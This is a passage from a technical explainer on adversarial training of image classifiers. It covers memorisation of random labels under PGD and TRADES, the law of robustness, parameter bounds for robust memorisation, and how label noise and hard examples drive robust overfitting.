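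| −0.001 | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

A tiny change in the weight makes the attacker push the input the other way, and the gradient triples. K is about 0.5 here, so the gradient's jump of 0.10 is as large as the bound permits. TRADES avoids the jump because, with weights this small, the predictions on clean and attacked inputs hardly differ, so the KL term and its gradient are almost zero. The total gradient stays at about −0.10 on both sides of the change.

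The theorem is not a sufficient explanation by itself, because an upper bound limits how much the gradient can jump but doesn't measure the actual jump in a real network. The bound also applies to true labels, on which PGD training converges. Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES, with 2βεK′ as its extra term, and acknowledge that comparing the two bounds requires knowing how K and K′ are related.

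Dong and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. Early in TRADES training, the gradient of the KL term was much smaller than that of the clean term. During the first 25 epochs, accuracy on clean training images began to rise while accuracy under attack did not. TRADES memorised the clean images first, then extended the fit to attacked ones. For comparison, they split the PGD training loss into the clean loss and the extra loss that the attack adds. Throughout the first 1,000 training steps, the gradient of the extra loss was larger, relative to that of the clean loss, than the KL term's was in TRADES.

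Moving the initial weights a short way in a random direction and recomputing the attack changed the PGD training gradient abruptly, even for small moves, while the TRADES gradient changed almost as smoothly as the clean one. Gradients on the same data also pointed in less similar directions from one epoch to the next under PGD training.

The runs with 80% label noise suggest why true labels cause no trouble. In ordinary training, correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first than wrongly labelled ones, which let the network begin to learn the classes. Under PGD training the two groups' gradients were almost the same size, and Dong and colleagues think the unstable gradients from wrong labels overwhelmed the useful ones. When all the labels are true, images of the same class presumably push the weights in similar directions, so the erratic parts of their gradients average out and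 the useful parts add up, which they can't do when the labels are random.

The most persuasive experiment changed the objective during training:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \gamma \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In this experiment, γ started at 0, which is ordinary training, and rose gradually to 1, which is PGD training. This time the network fitted the random labels. The final objective was the same one that had failed from a fresh start, so weights that satisfy it exist, and gradient descent can reach them when γ is raised gradually. This supports the view that PGD training has an optimisation problem, but it is weaker evidence that unstable gradients are the cause, because starting with an easier task might help for other reasons. The success at 1/255 is ambiguous for the same reason, since a smaller budget shrinks 2εK but also makes the task easier.

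### Can a complexity measure detect the memorisation?

Without regularisation, the two TRADES networks fitted their training images about equally well under PGD-10. The *robust generalisation gap*, the difference between training and test accuracy under attack, was 62 points with true labels and 99 points with random labels. A good measure of complexity should be higher for the random-label network.

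Dong and colleagues tried four measures on networks that they had trained with various combinations of labels and regularisers:

- The product of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the most that a layer's weights can stretch an input.
- The sum of the absolute values of the weights.
- The curvature of the loss as the input changes.
- The flatness of the adversarial loss as the weights move in a random direction.

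They divided the two measures of weight size by the margin of the network's outputs so that rescaling the outputs wouldn't change the result. Neither these measures nor input curvature reliably predicted the gap, and some networks trained on random labels scored as less complex than networks trained on true labels. Flatness in the weights predicted the gap better. The comparison covered too few networks to establish flatness as a dependable predictor, but it does show that low complexity on the other measures doesn't guarantee a small gap.

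This matters because spectral norms appear in published bounds on robust generalisation, and other researchers had penalised the sum of absolute weights to reduce the gap. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) later examined margin, smoothness and flatness measures across more than 1,300 CIFAR-10 models to find out when such measures capture the gap. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still calls finding a reliable measure a challenge, and cites evidence that increasing the margin beyond some point may worsen robust generalisation.

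Dong and colleagues also started TRADES training on true labels from weights that had memorised random labels. With plain gradient descent, the network reached lower test accuracy than one that started from random weights. When they added data augmentation, weight decay and momentum, the starting point made almost no difference. Regularisers can therefore help a network move away from memorised labels, even if they can't reliably prevent memorisation.

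### Would the fit survive a stronger attack?

The claim that networks can memorise adversarial examples with random labels rests on accuracy under PGD-10. Dong and colleagues used stronger attacks in the same paper, including PGD with 1,000 steps and AutoAttack, but only on test images and on networks trained with true labels. The paper therefore gives no tighter upper bound than 99.55% on *robust memorisation*, a stronger property that requires the network to give the assigned label at every point within the budget.

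PGD-10 was also close to the attack used in training. During training, the TRADES attack raises the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, while the test attack raises the loss on the label. These sound different, but suppose the network has memorised the label y and gives it a probability near 1 on the clean image. Every other term in the KL divergence then almost vanishes, and

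$$D\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \;\approx\; -\log p_\theta(x+\delta)_y \;=\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The more confidently the network fits the random labels, the closer the test comes to repeating the training attack, with the same budget and number of steps.

Training with TRADES can make PGD-10 overestimate a network's robustness. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained CIFAR-100 networks on true labels, changing only the random seed. One network had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD-10 but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, far below its accuracy under PGD-10, which is a sign of gradient masking. In some epochs, networks of this kind were more accurate on attacked training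 images than on clean ones, as with label leaking.

The problem was rare at β = 6, the value that Dong and colleagues used. Li and colleagues found it in none of six CIFAR-10 runs, and in one of ten CIFAR-100 runs with the smallest batch size they tried. However, these networks were all trained on true labels, and there is a warning sign in Dong and colleagues' SVHN results. Their TRADES network scored 59.50% under PGD-10 and 40.36% under AutoAttack, a difference of 19 points, compared with about 8 points for PGD training.

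The random-label experiment provides some evidence against widespread masking. The network classified roughly 10% of test images correctly, and PGD-10 found changes that made it misclassify nearly all of these, so the network's gradients were still useful to an attacker there. This doesn't settle the matter, because the gradients might be misleading only near the training images, where training shapes them. But multi-step training is much less prone to collapse than FGSM training. Even a loss of 19 points, as on SVHN, would leave the network matching about 80% of its random labels under attack, compared with 10% for guessing. The conclusion that networks have a large capacity for this kind of memorisation is therefore more secure than the figure of nearly 100%.

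*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, repeats Dong and colleagues' finding and notes that it depends on the training method, but omits that the attack took only ten steps. Running AutoAttack on the training images of a network trained on random labels would show how much that omission matters, and would take little compute.

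## How large must a network be to memorise robustly?

To memorise robustly, a network must output the assigned label at every point within a given distance of each training input, not only at the points that PGD-10 finds. This can take far more than the 2n + d weights that are enough to fit just the n training points in d dimensions.

In the earlier example, the points 1, 2 and 3 have labels 1, 0 and 1, and the V-shaped function |z − 2| fits them with one bend and a slope of 1. If the output has to equal the label everywhere within 0.3 of each point, the function must stay flat at 1 until 1.3, fall to 0 by 1.7, stay flat until 2.3 and climb back to 1 by 2.7. That takes four bends and a slope of at least 2.5. If the radius increases from 0.3 to 0.45, the slope has to be at least 10.

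Robust memorisation requires many more extra parameters in high dimensions. The 2n + d network reduces each image z to a single number, ⟨a, z⟩. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this number has a range of length ‖a‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries of a. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can move the number by (8/255)‖a‖₁ in either direction, so the allowed versions of one image can cover about 6.3% of the range, whatever a is. If the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over the range, about 3,100 others would fall within that stretch, most of them with different labels. To separate the allowed versions of different images, a network has to compute many more numbers from each image, and each number requires another 3,072 weights in a fully connected first layer.

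### The law of robustness

The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function measures how steep it can get. It is the smallest number for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'$$

If a network has Lipschitz constant L and outputs +1 at a training point, and the sign of the output decides the class, then the class cannot change within a distance of 1/L of that point. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness. A robust network can still have a large Lipschitz constant, because it can be flat around every training point and very steep in between.

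In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a *law of robustness*, which relates this constant to the number of parameters. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, list its assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so that even the best prediction from the input leaves some error.
- The function depends smoothly on p parameters, whose size grows at most polynomially with n and d.
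- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies *isoperimetry*, or from a mixture of such distributions.

Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant rarely strays far from its average:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

Here d is the input dimension and c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do inputs spread evenly over a sphere, if one scales them to a length of about 1. Under these assumptions, with high probability, any function in the class that fits n training labels to below the noise level has

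$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The argument starts with one function, chosen without reference to the data. With L = 1, c = 1 and d = 3,072, isoperimetry implies that its chance of differing from its average by at least 0.1 at a random input is less than one in two million. To fit the noise, the function would have to deviate in the right direction at many inputs, which has a probability of about exp(−nd/L²), up to constants in the exponent. But training can choose from many functions. Rounding each of the p parameters finely leaves about exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them can be expected to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

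For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The table shows the resulting minimum for L at several network sizes, with all omitted factors set to 1:

| Parameters | Minimum L, d = 3,072 | Minimum L, effective dimension 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 103,072 (the 2n + d construction) | 38.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.65 million (the small Inception network) | 9.7 | 0.95 |
| 15.4 million | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.10 |

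Only the trend is reliable, because the omitted factors are unknown. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten lowers the minimum by a factor of about 3.2.

The last column matters because, under the "manifold hypothesis", realistic images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness* that the relevant d may then be the dimension of that surface. If that dimension were 30 (a figure chosen only for illustration), nd would be 1.5 million, and the law would barely restrict the small Inception network. This would remove one proof that small networks cannot be robust, but would not show that they are. The law would also cover only steepness along the surface, whereas adversarial changes usually move off it.

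Real CIFAR-10 labels also contain little noise, so the table applies more naturally to random labels. In von Berg and colleagues' version of the law, the strength of the bound is proportional to how far training error falls below the lowest error the function class can achieve on new data. If that lowest error comes from 1% of labels being wrong, the bound is at most a fiftieth as strong as it is for random binary labels.

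Isoperimetry is the assumption that does most of the work. Wu and colleagues prove that without it the minimum falls to about √(n/p), which for the small Inception network is only 0.17. They also prove a minimum of about n^(1/d) that applies to any function that fits the data, however many parameters it has. The reason is crowding: among n points in a bounded region of d dimensions, some lie within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and the function may have to change label over that distance. With 50,000 points this gives 2.95 in ten dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072, so crowding is no obstacle for images at their pixel dimension. (The size limit on the parameters is also a real restriction, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up the case without it.)

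### From steepness to distance

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier because multiplying a network's outputs by 1,000 also multiplies L by 1,000 but leaves every predicted class unchanged. Von Berg and colleagues replace it with *class stability*, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They prove that if a classifier with p parameters fits noisy labels, its stability is at most about √(p/(nd)), again up to constants, when p is at least n and the dimension is high. With about as many parameters as images, the limit on CIFAR-10 is 1/√3,072, or 0.018, on a scale where inputs have a length of about 1. A limit that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows requires about nd parameters, as in the original law.

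They then trained networks of different widths to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and estimated stability by enlarging an attack until the prediction changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the theory, but the attack can only overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, and the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%. The theorem gives only an upper limit on stability and doesn't predict that ordinary training will come close to it, so the greater stability of the wider networks is a separate finding about training.

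### Parameter bounds for robust memorisation

Robust memorisation puts no limit on steepness between the neighbourhoods, so it needs bounds of its own. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measure the radius by a ratio ρ:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{radius of the ball around each training point}}{\text{half the shortest distance between points with different labels}}$$

A network robustly memorises the dataset at ratio ρ if it outputs the right label throughout every ball. Above ρ = 1, balls with different labels could overlap, which would make the task impossible.

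For N points in d dimensions, Kim and colleagues construct ReLU networks that do this for any labels. The number of parameters depends on ρ, leaving out logarithmic factors and a term of order d for the input layer:

- For ρ up to 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, the same as for fitting the points alone.
- From there up to 1/(5√d), about N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) are enough, if one accepts errors on an arbitrarily small part of each ball.
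- For larger ρ, about N·d²·ρ⁴ are enough.

In the smallest range, robustness needs no extra parameters, but this is of no practical use for images. For CIFAR-10, the range ends at a ratio of 7 × 10⁻⁸, where the ball around an image is too small to contain any other image with whole-number pixel values. In the largest range, doubling the radius multiplies the parameter count by sixteen.

They also prove that some datasets force the first hidden layer to have at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) units, each with d weights. The table evaluates both bounds at CIFAR-10's size:

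| Ratio ρ | Enough for any dataset (N·d²·ρ⁴) | Needed in the first layer for some datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 (1/√d) | 50,000 | 3,072 |
| 0.1 | 47 million | 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 29 billion | 2.4 million |
| 0.9 | 310 billion | 7.6 million |

The proof of the lower bound is short. Take d + 1 points: the origin, with one label, and the d unit vectors e₁ to e_d along the axes, with the other label. The origin is at distance 1 from each unit vector, so each ball has radius ρ/2. A first layer with m units multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows. If W gives the same result for a point near e_j and a point near the origin, later layers cannot tell them apart, and the network gets one of them wrong. The differences between two such points fill a ball of radius ρ around e_j, so every e_j must lie at least ρ from the null space of W, the set of inputs that W sends to zero. But the squared distances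 from the d unit vectors to this null space add up to at most m, so at least one distance is no more than √(m/d). Hence ρ ≤ √(m/d), or m ≥ ρ²d. ∎

The upper bound uses the same geometry. A suitable projection from d dimensions to m shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d) but does not shrink the balls around them. The balls stay apart if m is at least a constant times ρ²d. Each hidden layer of that width has on the order of ρ⁴d² weights, and the number of layers grows with N.

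The bounds in the two columns differ by a factor of more than 12,000 at ρ = 0.5. Kim and colleagues close this gap only for very small radii, though their bounds on *width* match up to logarithmic factors whenever there are more points than dimensions. Both columns give bounds for the hardest possible dataset, so a real set of photographs may need a much smaller network than either bound.

### Narrow networks

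In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) study how wide a network must be when its depth can grow as needed. A network six units wider than the input dimension can robustly memorise any dataset at any radius less than half the shortest distance between classes. For narrower networks, they prove that a width proportional to log N, where N is the number of data points, is enough, and that it is also necessary to keep the radius from shrinking as the dataset grows.

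The sufficiency result holds only for small robustness radii, of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. At CIFAR-10's size, the simplest bound shows that a width of 28 is sufficient for a radius of about 0.05% of the shortest distance between classes. For width k and N training examples, the number of layers is of order N·k·log k, or nearly seven million in this case, ignoring constant factors.

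The impossibility result is also weak at realistic sizes. It rules out a width of k when the radius exceeds 2,416·N^(−2/k) times the shortest distance between classes. For a width of 12, which is enough to fit the points without robustness, this excludes radii below the geometric maximum only once the dataset has more than about 10²² points. The theorem describes how width must grow as the dataset grows, but it gives almost no information about the width needed for 50,000 images.

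### What exists and what training finds

All the upper bounds come from choosing weights by hand, and Egosi and colleagues state that they study what networks can express rather than how optimisation behaves. The gap between what networks can express and what training achieves is large even without robustness. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the square-root bound implies that about 224 parameters could memorise random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Those labels contain about 166,000 bits, so each parameter would have to store about 740 bits. Including the logarithmic factors reduces this figure, but the language models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings stored only about 3.6 bits per parameter.

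Trained networks can also memorise robustly with far fewer weights than the general constructions suggest. The network that fitted random labels with TRADES had tens of millions of weights, not billions, though PGD-10 is the only evidence that it predicted those labels for every perturbation within the budget.

However, having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models. Enough parameters produce a smooth fit in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a very wide network's weights barely move and it behaves like a linear model, but not in a random-features model, which trains only the last layer on top of fixed random ones. Whether gradient descent favours stable classifiers in ordinary networks is still open.

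### Is spare capacity a help or a liability?

Mądry and colleagues recommend larger networks for robustness, partly because their smallest ones gave the same answer for every input when trained with PGD. The law of robustness seems to support them. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, argue instead that "extraneous capacity is actually a liability".

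Galloway and colleagues' evidence includes the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, 29 were almost entirely zero, and the other three had one non-zero weight each. A second, independently trained copy ended up in the same state. Galloway and colleagues ask why anyone should recommend more capacity when the network leaves most of its first layer unused. They also added the same constant to every pixel, which mostly changes the background and leaves the digits easy for a person to read. The network was more sensitive to this change than an undefended one.

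In a smaller experiment, linear classifiers were trained to tell threes from sevens, with their weights stored at different precisions. The model with the highest clean accuracy was the easiest to attack. Several undefended models with five to eight bits per weight were more robust than an adversarially trained model with 32.

These results are a reason not to equate capacity with robustness, but they don't show that spare capacity made the networks less robust. The later layers of the MNIST network used their filters more fully, and a network may need spare filters during training even if it doesn't use them in the end. Some of the constant shifts exceeded the 0.3 budget for which Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness. Telling threes from sevens is almost a linear problem, and most of the models started from a good solution, the difference between the average three and the average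 seven. Little of this carries over to CIFAR-10.

The positions also conflict less than they seem to, because the law applies to networks that fit noise. Fitting every label robustly requires a large network. A heavily regularised model that leaves wrong labels unfitted avoids this requirement, so it may not need to be large if misclassifying a few training images is acceptable. Galloway and colleagues prefer roughly this kind of model. Larger networks did slightly better in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where the wide network of Mądry and colleagues gained only 2.1 points on attacked test images.

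### Why the bounds don't reach new images

Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it for squared error. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, r the attack radius and E the clean training error. They show that

$$\text{attacked test error} - \text{attacked training error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{E} + L r\big)^2$$

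where test error means the expected error on new data. An attack of radius r changes the output by at most Lr, so the attacked training error is at most (√E + Lr)². On new data, no function can have an expected error below σ², with or without an attack.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and each is wrong with probability 10%, so σ² is 0.36. A function with L = 1 that fits every training label exactly has an attacked training error of at most 0.01 at a radius of 0.1, but its attacked error on new data is at least 0.36. Making the function smoother increases the guaranteed gap, because it lowers the attacked training error and does not change the minimum error on new data. In this setting, perfect robustness on noisy training data therefore implies a large error on new data.

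More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L from this gap. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound stays at about n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had found without attacks. For only those functions with a small attacked error, the bound also depends on the attack radius. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, and they report no experiments. Even if its unspecified constant were 1, the second bound would require more than 2^3,072 samples at CIFAR-10's pixel dimension, far more than any real image set contains.

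Von Berg and colleagues show that if every classifier in a class has high stability, the gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on new data is small. This result covers only clean accuracy. The stability is also an average over the whole data distribution, so measuring large distances around the training images alone would not establish it.

The existence theorems are even less informative about new images, because they hold for every labelling. Suppose a new image lies more than two radii from every training image. If we add it to the dataset with the label "cat", the theorem guarantees a network that robustly memorises the enlarged set, and if we label it "lorry" instead, there is another such network of the same size. Both networks are perfectly robust on the original training images, but they classify the new image differently.

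## Does memorising the training set make a network less robust?

Ordinary training can drive training error to zero even when some labels are wrong, often with little loss of accuracy on new images. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, argue that it is more harmful than test accuracy suggests. The network gives the wrong answer in a small region around every wrongly labelled image it has fitted. New images seldom fall in these regions by chance, but an attacker can alter them so that they do.

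### Wrong labels in ordinary training

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for data that form clusters. Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of all the data, that each ball contains at least c₂/k of the data, and that all the points in a ball belong to one class. Draw m training examples and flip each label with probability η. If

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

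then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error of at least c₁ against an attacker with a budget of 2ρ.

The proof is short. Each training example has a probability of at least ηc₂/k of landing in a given ball and having a flipped label. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most (1 − ηc₂/k)^m, which is no more than δ/k when m is this large. Over all k balls these chances add up to at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a training example whose wrong label the classifier has fitted. No two points in a ball are more than 2ρ apart, and the attacker can therefore move any input in the ball onto that example. ∎

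If the data form 100 clusters of equal size and 5% of the labels are flipped, about 15,200 training examples are enough for 95% confidence that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. A classifier that is wrong only at the roughly 760 mislabelled points would have perfect accuracy on new data but zero accuracy under attack.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this by taking one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and making 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one or the other. They flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 64/255. When the pixel noise was weak, the images of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the flipped labels, and its error stayed low even under attack. Stronger pixel noise made the images distinct enough for the network to fit every label. Error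 under attack then rose faster than ordinary test error, and for some flip rates it rose steeply while test error stayed near zero. A convolutional network trained on all of MNIST with some random labels showed the same pattern.

They also plotted the small network's internal representation of each image. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as the theorem suggests. After 20 training iterations, the network had learned the true labels but not the false ones. It had far fewer adversarial examples at that point than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted both.

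Whether a learner can fit false labels depends on the rules it can use. In another of their constructions, the data lie on a line, grouped around whole numbers, and the true label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number have an odd sum. A learner limited to rules of this kind cannot fit scattered false labels, so it makes some training errors, but it finds the true rule and resists small changes to the input. A learner that marks out intervals on the line can fit every label by placing a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. It can still be perfect on new data, but an attacker can make it wrong on at least 10% of inputs.

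Sanyal and colleagues blame vulnerability on overly simple decision boundaries as well as wrong labels, and say that removing the wrong labels does not make a network robust. When they trained a network on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and scored it on the broader groups, it was less vulnerable than one trained on the groups directly.

### A law for any distribution

Real images may not form such convenient clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a version that does not need them. Choose any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

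$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the noisy labels has an error of at least μ/4 against an attacker with budget ρ. Some of the balls may contain hardly any data, but Paleka and Sanyal show that enough of them are dense enough to catch a mislabelled example.

The law is informative when much of the data is packed tightly together. Suppose a fifth of the data lies in a cube whose sides are as long as the budget. If the budget limits how much each pixel can change, one ball covers this cube, so N is 1. With 5% label noise, about 3,000 examples are then enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error under attack is at least 5%.

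For data spread over the whole of pixel space, N is extremely large. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the law would apply to MNIST at a budget of 0.2 only with about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. Counting the cubes exactly lowers this to about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still impractical. Yet the MNIST networks of Sanyal and colleagues became vulnerable with tens of thousands of training images.

Perhaps images occupy only a low-dimensional part of pixel space, which would make N much smaller. Paleka and Sanyal checked this against earlier CIFAR-10 results. A DenseNet121 network had an 80% error rate under attack both with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001 and with 10% noise at a budget of 0.004. In k dimensions, the law implies that a budget four times as large should offset a noise rate 4ᵏ times smaller. Here the noise rate was seven times smaller, so k would be about 1.4, which seems too low because photographs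 surely vary in more than two ways.

Tightening the law much would require further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where d is large and some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples and still have almost no error under attack. With d = 3,072, that is about 19 trillion examples. The points are so far apart that an attacker can rarely get from a new point to a mislabelled one.

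A classifier can therefore fit a realistic number of wrong labels with little loss of robustness, but trained networks evidently lose more. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to produce some fits rather than others. Presumably, a false label affects a network's predictions over a much larger region than fitting that label requires. In theory, flipping labels uniformly at random does almost as much harm as an adversary flipping the same share. In experiments, human labellers' mistakes did less damage than random flips at the same rate, so tests with random labels may overstate the harm from ordinary labelling errors.

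### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training makes the region of error around a training image with a false label larger. A network that robustly fits the false label gives the wrong answer for every image within the perturbation budget of that training image, and an attacker can move another image into this region if it starts within twice the budget of the training image. However, adversarially trained networks also lose robustness when nearly all their labels are right.

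Rice, Wong and Kolter identified this problem in 2020 and named it *robust overfitting*. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. According to Dong and colleagues, Rice and colleagues found that weight penalties and data augmentation did no better than stopping training when test accuracy under attack peaked.

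Schmidt and colleagues reported a similar gap between attacked training and test images in 2018, and argued that robust generalisation needs more data than ordinary generalisation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, add that extra data has improved adversarial training more than ordinary training.

Dong and colleagues measured the decline in robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, against PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on test images under PGD-10 peaked at 52.64% and ended at 44.92%. Under AutoAttack, it fell from 47.74% to 41.84%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.75% to 84.82%.

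More images lost robustness than the net figures show. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares ResNet-18 networks at their peak and at the end of training. On average, 10.2% of test images had lost their robustness to PGD-20 by the end, while 3.3% had gained it. The final networks still classified more than 95% of the images that had lost robustness correctly without an attack, but their accuracy on these images dropped towards zero as the attack budget grew to 8/255. So by the end of training, smaller changes to these images were enough to fool the networks.

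### What do the networks memorise?

Dong and colleagues blame the *one-hot* labels used in training, which assign a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. When an image lies close to the boundary between classes, a label that is right for the clean image may be far too confident for the worst allowed version of it. They argue that such labels act like noise, and that memorising them makes the network less robust on new images.

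They offer two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the budget was small, where a confident label is more appropriate. Second, when they trained two networks from different random seeds, the same training images were hard for both. The rank correlation between the two networks' losses was 0.85, so about 92% of all pairs of images came in the same order. Hardness is thus largely a property of the images, but this alone does not show that fitting the hard ones causes the decline.

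To test the hard images more directly, Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then trained one network with the 5,000 hardest and another without them. The first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images, while the second scored close to 0%. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did fairly well on them. This suggests that networks fit the hardest images only by memorising them, though the ranking partly guarantees the result, because it selects images that networks tend to get wrong.

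Removing images from the training set gave stronger evidence that memorising hard images makes a network less robust. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised accuracy on test images from 51.80% to 53.36% under A³, an automated attack that chooses its starting points adaptively, while removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered it to 49.71%. The timing is also consistent with this explanation. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, training accuracy on the hard images rose and test accuracy under attack dropped, while training accuracy on the easy images stayed the same.

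Removing the hardest images also lowered clean accuracy, from 87.19% to 84.70%, so memorising them had some benefit. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that this is because some hard images are rare but genuine members of their class, such as an unusual kind of cat, and the test set contains a few like them. A network that memorises the rare training image gets the similar test images right. During training, though, it is hard to tell a rare image with a true label from a common one with a false label.

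*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives a different explanation, based on the features that networks lose. Some features belong to several classes. Wheels, for example, don't distinguish cars from lorries, but they help distinguish both from frogs. The paper measures how much a network relies on such features by comparing what each feature contributes to the scores of different classes on attacked images. In a network trained for 200 epochs, this reliance grew until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and then fell sharply.

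The paper proposes that shared features help at first but later make it harder to lower the training loss, because a wheel also raises the score for "lorry" when the right answer is "car". The network would then rely on features that belong to only one class. This step needs an additional assumption. If wheels raise the scores for "car" and "lorry" equally, they leave the gap between the two unchanged and widen the gap to "frog", which lowers the loss. Training would favour dropping them only if they competed with other features, for example for a limited amount of weight, or if they favoured the wrong class. The measurements show that losing shared features accompanies robust overfitting, but not that it causes it.

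The three explanations overlap. Confident labels are least appropriate for hard images, and a network that fits those images through their individual details may therefore rely less on shared features. All three also predict little decline at small budgets, so results at those budgets can't distinguish between them. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* traces ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to the same tendency to "over-memorise" particular training patterns. This explanation may be too broad, since catastrophic overfitting also occurred in the network with only four filters.

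### Shuffling the labels of the hardest images

A network should need the true labels of the hard images to learn anything general from them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, published in May 2026, tests this by shuffling those labels.

To find the hardest images, the paper trains 60 networks of the same architecture, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. It takes each network at its peak robust accuracy and attacks the training images with PGD-10. An image is *unlearnable* if all 60 networks misclassify it under this attack and *learnable* if all 60 classify it correctly. For ResNet-18, 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were unlearnable and 21,899 were learnable. Larger networks had fewer unlearnable images, with the number falling from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for a wide 34-layer network. Whether an image is unlearnable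 therefore depends on the architecture as well as the image.

They then shuffled the labels of only the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training. Although the network fitted the shuffled labels almost perfectly, its robust accuracy on test images rose, peaked and declined just as it did when every label was true. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, robust test accuracy was much lower than with true labels.

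So the true labels of these 5,217 images, about a tenth of the training set, contributed no more to robustness on new images than random labels did. Shuffling the labels of learnable images both removes useful information and adds labels that contradict a pattern the network would otherwise learn. This makes the comparison with those images harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the main result.

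Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with a wider network and their own ranking of image difficulty. Randomly labelling the 5,000 hardest images hardly changed robust test accuracy, but randomly labelling the 5,000 easiest made it decline throughout training. Clean accuracy fell in both cases, which again suggests that the true labels of hard images help the network classify unattacked images.

These results refine the explanation based on one-hot labels. On the hardest images, random labels did no more harm than true labels that were merely too confident. The harm therefore seems to come from fitting these images confidently at all, rather than from how wrong their labels are.

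The shuffling test shows that the network memorises the unlearnable images, but not that this causes the decline. A further experiment investigated the cause by replacing up to 20% of the images in learnable training sets with unlearnable ones. Robust test accuracy declined further during training when the set contained more unlearnable images.

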